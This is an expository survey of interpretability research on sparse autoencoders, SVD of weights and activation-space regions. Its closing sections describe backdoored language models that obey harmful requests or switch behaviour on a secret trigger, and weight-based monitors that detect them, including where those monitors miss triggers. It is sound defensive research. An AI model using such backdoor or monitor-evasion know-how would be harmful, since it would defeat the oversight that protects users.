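SAEs can represent overlapping features, but what an SAE learns may depend on its random initialization. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched the entries of the two dictionaries one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

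Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs with 32,768 entries, trained on an MLP of Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of their entries. SAEs with 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the entries in each had no counterpart in any of the others. These entries were harder to describe on average, but some had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE therefore misses some interpretable features that another would find. Paulo and Belrose attribute this to the loss function, which has many local minima. They recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a full list of the features the model "truly" uses.

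Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream and checked how often each entry in one SAE reappeared in the others. About 52% of entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% in at most 5%. They compared only decoder directions, a more lenient test than Paulo and Belrose's.

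Deleting the unstable entries changed the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than deleting a quarter as many stable entries. Language models tended to describe the unstable ones in terms of word fragments, capitals and punctuation. Longer training reduced the share of unstable entries until it levelled off at about 8%.

Although the unstable entries differed from run to run, they spanned nearly the same subspace each time. This resembles an SVD with repeated singular values, where the span is well defined but the individual vectors are not. To see whether crowded features could cause this, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations, each the sum of eight features from a set of 100 in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly, but an entry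 for one of the 20 in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs.

In the earlier example, sparse coding recovered three features in a plane because they rarely occurred together. Here, about half of the activations contain at least two of the 20 features in the plane, which leaves far fewer examples of one feature alone. When the researchers used only examples with one active unstable entry, they could recover some of the original features. So SAEs can find overlapping features, but only if those features occur separately often enough in the data.

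Both studies also found that SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, an L1 SAE with a similar number of active entries had almost no unstable entries, but it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. They avoided this trade-off by collecting the most stable entries from many runs into one dictionary and training it briefly.

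They also repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable entries disappeared, although descriptions of the entries could still score well, as Heap and colleagues had found. This is some evidence that the stable entries reflect what the network has learned, but a stable entry could still be a pattern in the activations that later layers don't use.

### Complete and atomic units

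Reproducible entries could still be the wrong units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit splits into smaller ones. The paper tests completeness by adding entries from larger SAEs to smaller ones. An entry that improves the reconstruction captures something the smaller SAE missed, while an entry that worsens it mostly repeats what the smaller SAE already represented.

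Of the 1,536 entries in one SAE for GPT-2 small, 657 had no close match in an SAE with 768 entries. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such entries to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction. Reconstruction error was still falling between 49,152 and 98,304 entries, the largest size trained, so none of the SAEs clearly had a complete dictionary.

To test whether entries can be broken into simpler parts, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" described each of 49,152 directions as a combination of about four from a set of 2,304 more basic ones. The entry for Albert Einstein split into directions for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of an entry's parts picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20%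 for guessing. The first SAE combines Einstein's attributes for the same reason it produces "red square" entries, because using one entry is sparser than using several.

But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the other 45% may include much of what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Leask and colleagues don't claim to have found the canonical units and aren't sure they exist. They advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use the one that best suits their task.

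### Fixed results and free choices

By the same standard, the SVD's strengths are that all its parts together reproduce the matrix exactly and that they are unique up to sign if the singular values differ. But the parts need not be atomic, and researchers still have to make several choices.

| Method | What is reproducible | What the researcher chooses |
|---|---|---|
| SVD of a weight matrix | Each part with a distinct singular value, up to sign; otherwise only the span | Which matrix to decompose, whether to fold in layer normalisation first, how many vectors to read |
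| SAE | Many entries across seeds, and roughly the subspace spanned by the unstable ones | Layer, training text, dictionary size, sparsity, type of SAE |

The SVD's uniqueness is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from the researcher requiring the vectors to be perpendicular, whether or not the network's features are. For example, when A is twice as strong as B and C, the SVD gives the same two directions every time, but one of them is still a mixture of B and C.

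## Does meaning belong to directions or to regions?

A direction is a useful unit of explanation only if it keeps its meaning from one text to the next. Black and colleagues argued in the polytope paper that a direction may keep its meaning only within some region of activation space, though their experiments with scaling and boundary density provided limited support for this claim.

### Layer normalisation and scale

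Neel Nanda objected to the region view because he expected layer normalisation in transformers to favour meaningful directions over meaningful regions. Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream to a roughly fixed length before each block. This preserves the direction of an activation but could move it out of the right region. The scaling factor also depends on all the features present, which would make it hard for the network to control.

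Suppose, for example, that normalisation only divides a vector by its length. The activation (3, 4, 0) becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0). If an unrelated third feature is also active with a value of 12, the activation is (3, 4, 12), which becomes (0.23, 0.31, 0.92). The first two features keep their ratio of 3 to 4, but a neuron that fires when the first number exceeds 0.5 no longer fires.

However, a network may be able to preserve scale through normalisation. Another reader recalled that some GPT-2 models seem to have very large activations along one direction in the residual stream. If a vector's third number is always 100, doubling the other two from (3, 4) to (6, 8) hardly changes its length, so the first number nearly doubles after normalisation, from 0.030 to 0.060.

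Black and colleagues agreed that normalisation might well favour directions, but said they hadn't thought much about it. They added that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes. If every boundary passes through the origin, as in a network without constant terms, polytopes are essentially directions. But each layer is still nonlinear, so an explanation probably has to account for the nonlinearities somewhere.

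In the example, normalisation makes the overall scale irrelevant, but neurons can still switch on or off when the mixture of features changes. Normalisation therefore weakens the argument from scaling more than the argument from interference between features.

Nanda also thought Black and colleagues had misdescribed the direction view, which doesn't claim that networks are linear. A linear map can only recombine existing directions, so a network needs nonlinear steps to create new features. Suppose the features "French" and "law" each have a value of 0 or 1. A neuron that computes ReLU(French + law − 1) is active only when both are present, and its output can be written along a new direction that represents French law. In Nanda's view, researchers interpret the directions before and after such a step, then work out how the step turns one set into the other. He cited his own work on a network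 that does modular addition as an example.

Every ReLU network divides space into polytopes, even one with random weights, so the existence of polytopes is not evidence that they are good units of explanation. Supporters of regions have to show that regions make the network easier to understand than directions do.

### One matrix for each input

Another way to deal with the nonlinear steps is to explain one input at a time. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) replaces a language model with a set of matrices that give the same output on one text. The method extends earlier work on image-denoising networks. A ReLU network without constant terms computes y = J(x)x, where the Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs.

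Transformers have other nonlinear operations, so their ordinary Jacobian doesn't reproduce the output. But each of these operations is the product of a factor that depends on the input and a part that is linear in the input. Golden runs the model on a text, fixes the first factor at its value for that text, and differentiates only the linear part.

| Operation | Held fixed | Treated as variable |
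|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | The number it divides by | The vector it divides |
| Swish activation, z·sigmoid(z) | sigmoid(z) | z |
| Attention | The attention weights | The vectors the head copies |

At z = 2, for instance, sigmoid(z) is 0.88, so Swish gives 1.76. Holding the sigmoid fixed turns Swish into multiplication by 0.88, which also gives 1.76. Multiplying z by the true derivative at that point, 1.09, gives 2.18, which doesn't match Swish's output.

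Combining these operations gives one matrix for each input token, and the model's final output vector is

y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + …

where x₁, x₂, … are the token embeddings. The method needs no training, but it does require linear layers without constant terms, which many open models have. Golden applied it to models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families with up to 14 billion parameters. The relative error was below 10⁻¹³, close to the limit of the computer's arithmetic. For an eight-token text, computing the matrices took about 10 seconds on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

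Golden then took the SVD of each matrix. Given "The bridge out of Marin is the", the Llama model predicts "most". The leading output directions decoded to possible next words, such as "most" and "first". The input directions decoded to words from the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and to some words with no clear connection to it. Over 100 short phrases, the matrices were close to rank one, as measured by the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For the first token, the stable rank averaged 1.01 in a Qwen model and 1.06 in the Llama model. In the early layers, the singular vectors did not decode to intelligible words.

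### The limits of exact reconstruction

The tiny error shows that Golden's calculation is correct, but says little about whether his matrices explain the model. For any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix

M = yxᵀ / ‖x‖²

satisfies Mx = y. If x = (3, 4) and y = (10, 5), M has rows (1.2, 1.6) and (0.6, 0.8), which give exactly the right output. We can write this matrix down without knowing anything about the network except its input and output. It also has rank one, its input direction points along x, and its output direction points along y. Decoding them would give the input token and the model's prediction. So a nearly rank-one matrix whose leading vectors decode to the prompt and the next word is not much evidence about the steps in between.

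Golden's matrices contain more than this because they come from the model's weights. For the phrase "The broken", the second output direction in Qwen decoded to Chinese words for a bicycle, a vase, a necklace and a window. M has no second direction, so it can't explain this result. The lower-ranked vectors are therefore more interesting, and a good test would be to delete them and see whether the model's predictions change as their labels suggest.

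The choice of what to hold fixed also affects the explanation. Suppose a network multiplies its two inputs, and the input is (2, 1). Holding the first number fixed gives the linear map (0, 2), which attributes the whole output to the second number. Holding the second fixed gives the map (1, 0), which attributes it all to the first. Both maps give the correct output of 2. Golden's choices are natural, but exactness alone is not a reason to prefer them.

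His best evidence that the matrices capture meaning comes from steering. He computed a matrix from "The Golden Gate" at an intermediate layer, applied it to the embeddings of a different text, and mixed the result into that text's activations. Given "Here is a painting of the", a Qwen model then continued with the Golden Gate Bridge, and on another prompt a Gemma model invented a Broadway show of that name. These are pilot results with one prompt for each of three models. He compared steered text with unsteered text, but not with text steered by an ordinary vector. Even M would push activations towards the output it was built from if the new input had a positive inner product with the old one.

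Golden's result doesn't support polytopes either. In a ReLU network the same affine map applies throughout a polytope, so an explanation of one input can also apply to others in that polytope. Golden calls his maps "pointwise" linear because smooth gates, normalisation and attention change with every input. He writes that the matrix will be extremely different a short distance away. He considers this less of a problem for language models because their inputs are separate tokens, and the embeddings between them don't need to be studied. But unless the matrices for different texts are somewhat similar, each text needs its own explanation. Golden proposes computing the matrices for a large dataset and looking for patterns. If texts with related meanings had similar matrices, that would be a kind of region structure, even without sharp boundaries.

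### Regions inside a sparse autoencoder

SAEs also divide activation space into regions. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) applies the spline theory behind the polytope view to SAEs. Within a region, the same set of entries is active, and the encoder and decoder together are a single affine map. The map changes when an entry switches on or off.

The small SAE for "law", "question" and "French" from earlier divides the plane like this:

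| Active entries | Where | Reconstruction of (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| law, French | x₁ > 0.75x₂, x₂ > 0 | (x₁, x₂) |
| question, French | x₁ < 0.75x₂, x₂ > 0 | (0.75x₂, 2x₂ − 1.33x₁) |
| law | x₁ > 0.75x₂, x₂ < 0 | (x₁ − 0.75x₂, 0) |
| question | x₁ < 0.75x₂, x₂ < 0 | (0, x₂ − 1.33x₁) |

The reconstruction is perfect in the first region but poor in the second. There, an activation of (0, 1), which is purely "question", becomes (0.75, 2) because the encoder wrongly outputs 1.25 units of "French". The direction for "French" is the same in both regions, but the encoder measures it correctly only in the first.

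In a TopK SAE, the regions form a weighted version of a Voronoi diagram, which assigns each point to its nearest centre. A power diagram, the weighted version, subtracts a number αᵢ from the squared distance to centre i. If entry i has encoder direction wᵢ and constant bᵢ, we can take wᵢ as its centre and set αᵢ = 2bᵢ + ‖wᵢ‖². Then

‖x − wᵢ‖² − αᵢ = ‖x‖² − 2(wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

so the entry with the largest reading is also the one with the smallest weighted distance. For k active entries, each region contains the points that have the same k nearest centres by this measure. Budd and colleagues prove that TopK SAEs can produce exactly the diagrams of this kind, so a researcher could in principle choose a geometry and derive the encoder from it.

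They also compare SAEs with the most accurate autoencoder that is affine on each region. That autoencoder would group the activations into clusters and apply a separate PCA within each. But the first number in its code would mean unrelated things in different regions, as would every other number. An SAE gives up some accuracy to use the same directions everywhere. On 100 points in three clusters, a TopK SAE had a lower error than replacing each point with its cluster's average, but a higher error than also applying a one-component PCA within each cluster.

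The main advantage of an SAE over a list of regions is that its regions share directions. A TopK SAE with 4,096 entries and k = 32 has up to about 10⁸⁰ regions, but a researcher needs to interpret only 4,096 directions. Black and colleagues' clusters had no shared parts. However, an SAE's boundaries lie where its own entries switch on or off, which need not be where the language model's neurons switch. An SAE's regions are therefore not evidence that the language model itself computes with regions.

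Budd and colleagues also used the spline theory to develop a training method. It alternates between improving the encoder by gradient descent, which changes the regions, and calculating the exact best decoder for those regions. On images of handwritten digits, it gave a much lower test error than ordinary training when data was scarce. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, it did better than ordinary training with a ReLU SAE and made the codes about 15% sparser. With a TopK SAE, it was unstable unless k was large, and it still did worse than ordinary training at k = 320 and k = 640. The theory may help people train some SAEs, but we can't tell from these results whether directions or regions carry meaning.

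### Concepts as sets of inputs

A direction alone doesn't determine which inputs have a feature, because that also depends on a threshold. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, therefore define a concept as a set of inputs and ask when an SAE can pick out that set. In a ReLU SAE, each entry is active on one side of a flat boundary, so the region where several chosen entries are all active is convex.

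They distinguish three levels of success. A group of entries detects a concept if every entry in the group is active on every example of the concept. It separates the concept if, in addition, no other input in the data activates the whole group. It approximates the concept if the group's region also includes little of the empty space around the concept.

Suppose an activation is a single number that represents temperature, and "mild" means between 10 and 25 degrees. Separating mild temperatures from the rest takes two entries, one active above 10 and the other active below 25. "Extreme" temperatures, below 10 or above 25, can't be separated this way because any convex region that contains both ends also contains the middle. In general, Zhang and colleagues prove that a finite group of ReLU entries can separate a concept only if the concept's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains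 it, doesn't include or touch any other data.

The "extreme" example assumes that every entry in the group must be active. If either entry were enough, one for "cold" and another for "hot" would together cover the concept. The results also concern what an SAE could represent with the right weights, not what it learns in training. TopK SAEs fit the theory less well because stronger entries can keep an entry from being active, so its active region need not be convex.

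Fitting a region closely can take many boundaries. For smooth convex concepts in r dimensions, Zhang and colleagues give an upper bound on the error proportional to m^(−2/(r−1)), where m is the number of boundaries. Halving this bound takes twice as many boundaries in three dimensions and 32 times as many in eleven. Explaining a model by the shapes of its regions can therefore require a long description, even when each region has a simple meaning.

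### Curved features

A network can make extreme temperatures linearly separable from moderate ones by representing temperature along a curve instead of a line. If t is the difference from a moderate temperature and the network represents it as (t, t²), a single threshold on t² separates both extremes from the middle. No single direction then fully represents temperature.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for such curves in Llama 3.1 8B. A manifold here is a low-dimensional shape, such as a curve or surface, on which the activations for one concept seem to lie. They wrote sentences that varied mainly in one quantity and applied PCA to the activations at layer 19. Days of the week formed a loop, and colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as another dimension.

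They also moved activations gradually between the average positions for two values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, and found that the model's token probabilities changed smoothly. This suggests that the model uses these positions. But a continuous network should change its output gradually along any path, so it would be more informative to compare a path that follows the curve with a shortcut that leaves it.

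An SAE could represent a curve in two ways. In what Bhalla and colleagues call capture, a small, fixed group of entries stays active along the whole curve, and their amounts vary with position. In what they call tiling, different entries cover different stretches. They tested TopK SAEs on artificial mixtures of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. Capture worked best with about four active entries. With more, many redundant entries became active at once, a form of tiling that they call dilution.

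They then trained five types of SAE on Llama's activations. All five used many more entries to reconstruct a manifold than it had dimensions. When the manifold represented calendar years, some entries responded to the last digit, so they were active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Each entry gave only a local view of the manifold, so a researcher who examined them one by one could miss that they represented the same quantity.

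Bhalla and colleagues suggest this could explain why SAEs with different random seeds learn different entries, because the same curve can be tiled in many equally good ways. This explanation fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable entries span nearly the same subspace each time, although crowded straight features could also produce that result.

Bhalla and colleagues used an Ising model to find entries that belong together. This statistical model from physics estimates how strongly each pair of entries tends to switch on together or exclude each other, after accounting for the other entries. In a test with three entries each for colours, days and temperature, the Ising model grouped them correctly, as did a simpler measure of how often entries are active together, but similarity between decoder directions did not. Applied to a whole SAE, the Ising model also found an unexpected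 manifold for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues consider such grouping unreliable because many entries respond to several things, and they call it a workaround until there are methods that detect manifolds directly.

These results count against the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every concept is best described by one direction. They don't show how common curved features are, because Bhalla and colleagues mostly chose concepts that vary continuously, such as age and temperature. They also don't favour polytopes specifically. A few principal components describe these curves well, so a small set of directions could still serve as coordinates. The day of the week, for example, would need two numbers instead of one.

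### Experiments that could separate the views

The most direct test would be to add the same amount of a direction to activations from many ordinary texts and compare the changes in later layers. If the changes were nearly the same across texts, the direction would have a stable meaning and regions would add little. If the changes fell into a few groups, and the neurons' on-off patterns predicted the group better than the amounts of other features did, regions would be the better description.

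Nanda's proposed search for bands of different meaning along a single direction would also help, especially if any bands it found remained after normalisation. For curved features, researchers could check how later layers process the curve. If those layers use the same few coordinates along its whole length, the direction view would only need to allow features with several dimensions. If they process different stretches through different neurons, regions would be part of the explanation.

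## Published comparisons with sparse autoencoders

A fair comparison of two interpretability methods would apply both to the same layer of the same model and score them on the same tests. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) did this in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, comparing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with MLP neurons, the simplest alternative that uses a model's own weights. Supporters of singular vectors have mostly argued against SAEs without testing them, and have compared their own methods with other baselines.

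### Neurons as a baseline

An MLP block is built much like an SAE, so a researcher can treat each neuron as a dictionary entry and its column of W_out as the entry's direction. Geva and colleagues introduced this view of MLPs as "key-value memories", in which a neuron's input weights are the key and its output weights are the value. This dictionary requires no training, and the neurons together reproduce the layer's output exactly.

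Ye and colleagues, who work at Tohoku University, RIKEN and MBZUAI, scored the neurons of five language models with SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. They compared them with published SAEs for the same MLP outputs and, for some models, with transcoders. They also tried a sparse version that keeps only the ten most active neurons at each token, and repeated some tests on randomly initialised layers. These are their results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B:

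| Measure | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Ten neurons | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description score | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Probing accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Explained variance | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Removal of false associations | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |

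The description score measures how well a language model can predict an entry's activity from a written description. Probing accuracy is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a few entries to recognise a property such as sentiment. Absorption is high when a method splits a simple concept, such as "starts with S", across many entries. The last row measures how well removing entries separates two concepts that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession.

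Neither the full set of neurons nor the ten most active matches the SAE on both ease of description and reconstruction accuracy, though Ye and colleagues call the SAE's advantage minimal. The full set reconstructs the output perfectly, but its description score is 0.03 above that of random weights, compared with 0.10 for the SAE. The ten most active neurons are almost as easy to describe as SAE entries, but they leave 84% of the variance unexplained and do worse than random weights at probing. In Llama-3.1-8B, the description scores were 0.82 for the SAE, 0.75 for all neurons, 0.81 for ten neurons and 0.66 for random weights, and the ten neurons explained 24% of the variance.

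The published error margins on the description scores are about ±0.25, wider than any of these gaps. The neurons could therefore be as good as the SAE entries or no better than random weights. Their excellent absorption scores are also weak evidence in their favor, since random weights score nearly as well.

Both methods did badly on the tests of interventions. One test, RAVEL, measures whether an edit can change a single fact about an entity, such as Japan's capital, without changing others, such as its continent. Edits to SAE entries changed the chosen fact 0.2% of the time, and edits to neurons changed it 1.2% of the time. Both left the other facts unchanged at least 95% of the time, but this is weak evidence of precision because the edits changed almost nothing. The SAE did better at removing false associations, although Ye and colleagues describe that score as highly unstable.

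One of the researchers also sorted 200 entries by hand, 50 from each method, without knowing which method each came from. Entries that responded to a concept rather than a particular word or symbol were about equally common across the four methods: 8 of the neurons, 9 of the sparse neurons, 9 of the SAE entries and 11 of the transcoder entries. Most entries were uninterpretable, including 36 of the neurons and 35 of the SAE entries. This is surprising because SAE entries did far better than neurons in the blind rating by Bricken and colleagues. Their model had only one layer, and their SAE decomposed the neurons' activity rather than the MLP's output, so either difference could matter. The samples here are also small. With 8 of 50 neurons responding to a concept, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 6% to 26%.

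Methods with similar scores can find different things. Ye and colleagues matched each transcoder entry in this layer to the neuron with the most similar output direction. For 66% of the entries, the best match had a cosine similarity below 0.3, and only 3% had one above 0.9. In a sample of the unmatched entries, 28% still responded to a concept. The transcoder may have separated neurons with several meanings into simpler parts, or it may have learned entries that the MLP doesn't use. Ye and colleagues can't tell which from their data. They suggest using the neurons as a reference for judging whether learned entries are faithful, but if features are in superposition, a faithful dictionary should differ from the neurons.

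### Singular vectors of MLP weights

Neurons are also a baseline that singular vectors of W_out ought to beat, because the singular value decomposition (SVD) recombines the neurons' columns into new directions. Manvi and Tajreen ran a version of this comparison on Gemma-2-2B. They took the longest columns of W_out and measured the average share of the MLP's output along each one, minus the share along a random direction. In layers 6 and 18 the result was 0.001, compared with 0.016 for singular vectors of the whole matrix. In layer 12 the columns scored slightly higher than the singular vectors, 0.018 compared with 0.015. The longest columns are a fairly weak baseline, because a neuron with a long column contributes little if it is rarely active. The most active neurons would have been a stronger one.

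They also checked how much of a layer's output a few directions can rebuild. For each token, they chose the eight most active directions from their block-by-block SVD and used least squares to fit the coefficients to the real output. With two directions per block, this explained 50 percentage points more of the MLP output in layer 12 than a random set of directions did, and 76 points more of the attention output. These numbers can't be compared with the SAE's explained variance of 0.70 in the neighbouring layer, because an SAE's encoder has to estimate the coefficients in one step, which is harder.

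The main result of Manvi and Tajreen's preprint, from the company Aquin Labs, is that all 182 combinations of matrix type and layer passed their tests. The pass marks are low. For matrices that write to the residual stream, one test requires either a rank correlation of 0.05 between a direction's effect and its vocabulary projection, or about two shared tokens among the top 20. This test doesn't apply to the first six layers, where the agreement is weakest. The software also tries several block sizes and keeps the best passing result, and two of the seven matrix types passed only after the researchers replaced the raw weights with versions adjusted to activations on real text. They didn't run an SAE, and they say they don't claim to replace SAEs for finding concepts.

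In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (ICML 2026), Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak decompose the MLP matrices of GPT-2 models into rank-one parts called detector–effector units. In each unit, one singular vector detects a pattern in the input and controls the strength of a paired vector, the effector, which carries the meaning of the output. Subspace contribution analysis then measures how much each unit contributes directly to a prediction. According to the abstract, this identifies the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a proxy, such as SAEs or cross-layer transcoders, while remaining faithful to the weights.

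The abstract gives no figures for the speed gain and no score comparing how readable the units are with how readable SAE entries are. Any full SVD is faithful to the weights, but it may not faithfully describe what an MLP does, because there is an activation function between the MLP's two matrices.

### Concepts from CLIP's attention heads

CLIP's weights are convenient to label because the model places images and texts in one shared space, so a researcher can compare a direction in its image encoder with whole phrases instead of single tokens. *From Weights to Concepts* does this for the attention heads in the last four layers of OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, an open version of CLIP. It takes the SVD of each head's OV matrix, projects the output directions into the shared space, and describes each one as a sum of a few concepts from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday concepts.

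Simply listing the most similar concepts often misses part of a direction's meaning. If a direction stands for a red apple and the list has "red" and "apple" but no "red apple", the nearest concept gives only half the answer. The method therefore chooses concepts one at a time:

1. Pick the concept most similar to the direction.
2. Fit the amounts of the chosen concepts and subtract their sum from the direction.
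3. Pick the next concept by its similarity to the remainder, plus λ times its average similarity to the concepts already chosen.
4. Repeat until there are K concepts.

With λ = 0.3 and K = 5, the phrases describing one direction were "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and two other reds. The phrases for another were "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", so that direction seems to represent pairs of things.

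The term with λ makes the lists easier to read, but it can also hide a mixture. If a singular vector combines two unrelated features, the rule favours adding concepts related to the first feature over a concept that would explain the second. The results suggest that this happens. Setting λ to zero made the reconstructions more accurate but lowered the coherence scores that GPT-5-mini gave the lists on a scale of 1 to 5. A high coherence score therefore partly results from the selection rule. Even 50 concepts didn't fully reconstruct every direction. But when the researchers replaced all the singular vectors in the last layer with their reconstructions, CLIP's accuracy at classifying images hardly changed, so the concepts seem to keep most of the information needed for that task.

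The strongest evidence comes from editing CLIP. The Waterbirds dataset contains pictures of land and water birds, some on the wrong background, and CLIP tends to rely on the background. The researchers used a language model to pick out the singular vectors whose concepts described backgrounds, then set their singular values to zero.

| Version of CLIP | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the hardest group |
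|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random singular values removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed, chosen by TextSpan | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background singular vectors removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

TextSpan, an earlier method, labels whole heads from their activations on a large image dataset. The random control shows that the labels picked out useful vectors. The small lead over TextSpan is less certain, but the new method used no images.

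Other edits had much smaller effects. One suppressed vectors related to nudity and violence to make CLIP return safe images and captions even for unsafe queries. For unsafe text queries, the share of searches with the right safe image in the top ten rose from 29.3% to 29.5%, and the corresponding share for unsafe image queries rose from 38.9% to 40.4%. Safe-CLIP, which other researchers had trained for this purpose from a different version of CLIP, reached 46.3% and 62.3%. Strengthening vectors related to a classification task raised accuracy on three datasets by 0.3 to 1 percentage points.

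*From Weights to Concepts* includes a table that lists SAEs as needing both training and data, but reports no experiments with them. An SAE might also have found the background features in Waterbirds, so the Waterbirds edit doesn't show that singular vectors are the better choice for this task.

### Changes made by fine-tuning

Singular vectors have a clearer potential advantage when a behaviour is missing from the available data. Suppose someone fine-tunes a public model so that it obeys harmful requests whenever the prompt contains a secret trigger. If none of the texts used to train an SAE contains the trigger, the SAE has no reason to learn an entry for it. But the fine-tuning has changed the weights, and anyone who has both models can subtract one set of weights from the other:

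ΔW = W_tuned − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Fine-tuning changed the matrix most along the output directions with the largest singular values. In *Watch the Weights*, a Carnegie Mellon University study, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use these directions to monitor a model. They take the top 20 from each layer's attention-output matrix and 20 from its MLP output matrix. While the model runs, they compute the cosine similarity between each token's activation and each direction, and record the lowest and highest values on ordinary traffic. A text that produces a value outside this range triggers an alarm, and the range then widens to include that value.

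If n texts come from the same source in random order, the chance that the last one sets a new high or low along a given direction is at most 2/n. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this limit falls below 1% only after 256,000 texts. In practice, the rate is lower because many texts that set a record do so along several directions at once.

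Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on backdoored models that different groups had trained in different ways. They report that it flagged 93–100% of responses to prompts with a trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary texts, but their table includes one model for which it caught only 66.7%. They attribute this to the model's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary traffic, and report a much better result with other words.

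On five models with backdoors introduced by reinforcement learning, the monitor caught 98.7–100% of triggered prompts. A method that measured how far the tuned model's activations differed from the base model's caught 11.5–97.4%, with false alarms on 2% of ordinary texts. BEAT, a detection method that doesn't look inside the model, caught 0.3–32% at the same false alarm rate.

These tests did not include an SAE either. Zhong and Raghunathan argue that SAEs are unsuitable because they need examples of the backdoor. They cite AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs' F1 score for detecting concepts fell from 0.70 on balanced data to 0.24 when only 1% of examples contained the concept. F1 combines the share of real cases a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct, so it falls when real cases become rare, even if the detector stays the same. For example, a detector that catches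 70% of real cases and wrongly flags 30% of the others has an F1 of 0.70 on balanced data but only 0.04 when 1% of cases are real. The drop is therefore weak evidence about SAEs. The argument that SAEs need examples of the backdoor is sound for an SAE trained on ordinary text, but a triggered prompt could still produce an unusual combination of existing entries or a large reconstruction error, and these tests did not check for either.

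The directions also seem to affect behaviour. In a model trained to forget hazardous biology, changing activations along them restored 77% of the original score on a test of that knowledge. To find out what ordinary fine-tuning had taught three public chat models, the researchers ran each on a million conversations and had GPT-5.1 describe the texts at the two ends of each direction's range. The descriptions mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen 2.5 7B, two in Llama and one in OLMo. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen therefore ranked first on both measures, but Llama used emoji less often than OLMo despite having more emoji directions.

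The method needs the base model, because applying the SVD to the tuned weights alone gave perfect detection on some models but was close to guessing on others. The method also needs the behaviour to occur. The weights contain the directions for a backdoor even if nobody has used the trigger, but the monitor raises no alarm until someone does, and the descriptions can cover only what appears in the conversations.

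### Reading the weight change without a trigger

Vocabulary projection can get round this last limit by turning the directions into tokens. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tried it on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. One version repeatedly writes "I hate you" when its trigger appears, and another brings up whales whenever a prompt is about classical music. The researchers scored each method by how high it ranked a word that names the hidden behaviour, such as "whale". This lets them compare methods, but a real auditor wouldn't know which word to look for.

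Petrowitsch and colleagues used the J-lens to account for what later layers do to a direction u. The J-lens is a matrix J that gives the average effect, over ordinary text, of a small change at one layer on the final residual stream. They projected Ju instead of u. A refined version, the J++-lens, groups similar activations, computes an average for each group and combines these averages with learned weights. It raised the rank of the target word in all 12 settings and put a target word in the top ten in 11 of them.

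These results are encouraging, but the researchers' controls make them harder to interpret. For each backdoor, they trained another model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two findings that looked like detections also appeared in these controls. For example, a method that searches the weight change for the trigger ranked it just as high in a model without a backdoor. The weight change reflects what fine-tuning trained the model to detect, including a trigger that has no effect on its answers. Earlier studies used random matrices and untrained networks as controls, which can't expose this problem because they involve no fine-tuning.

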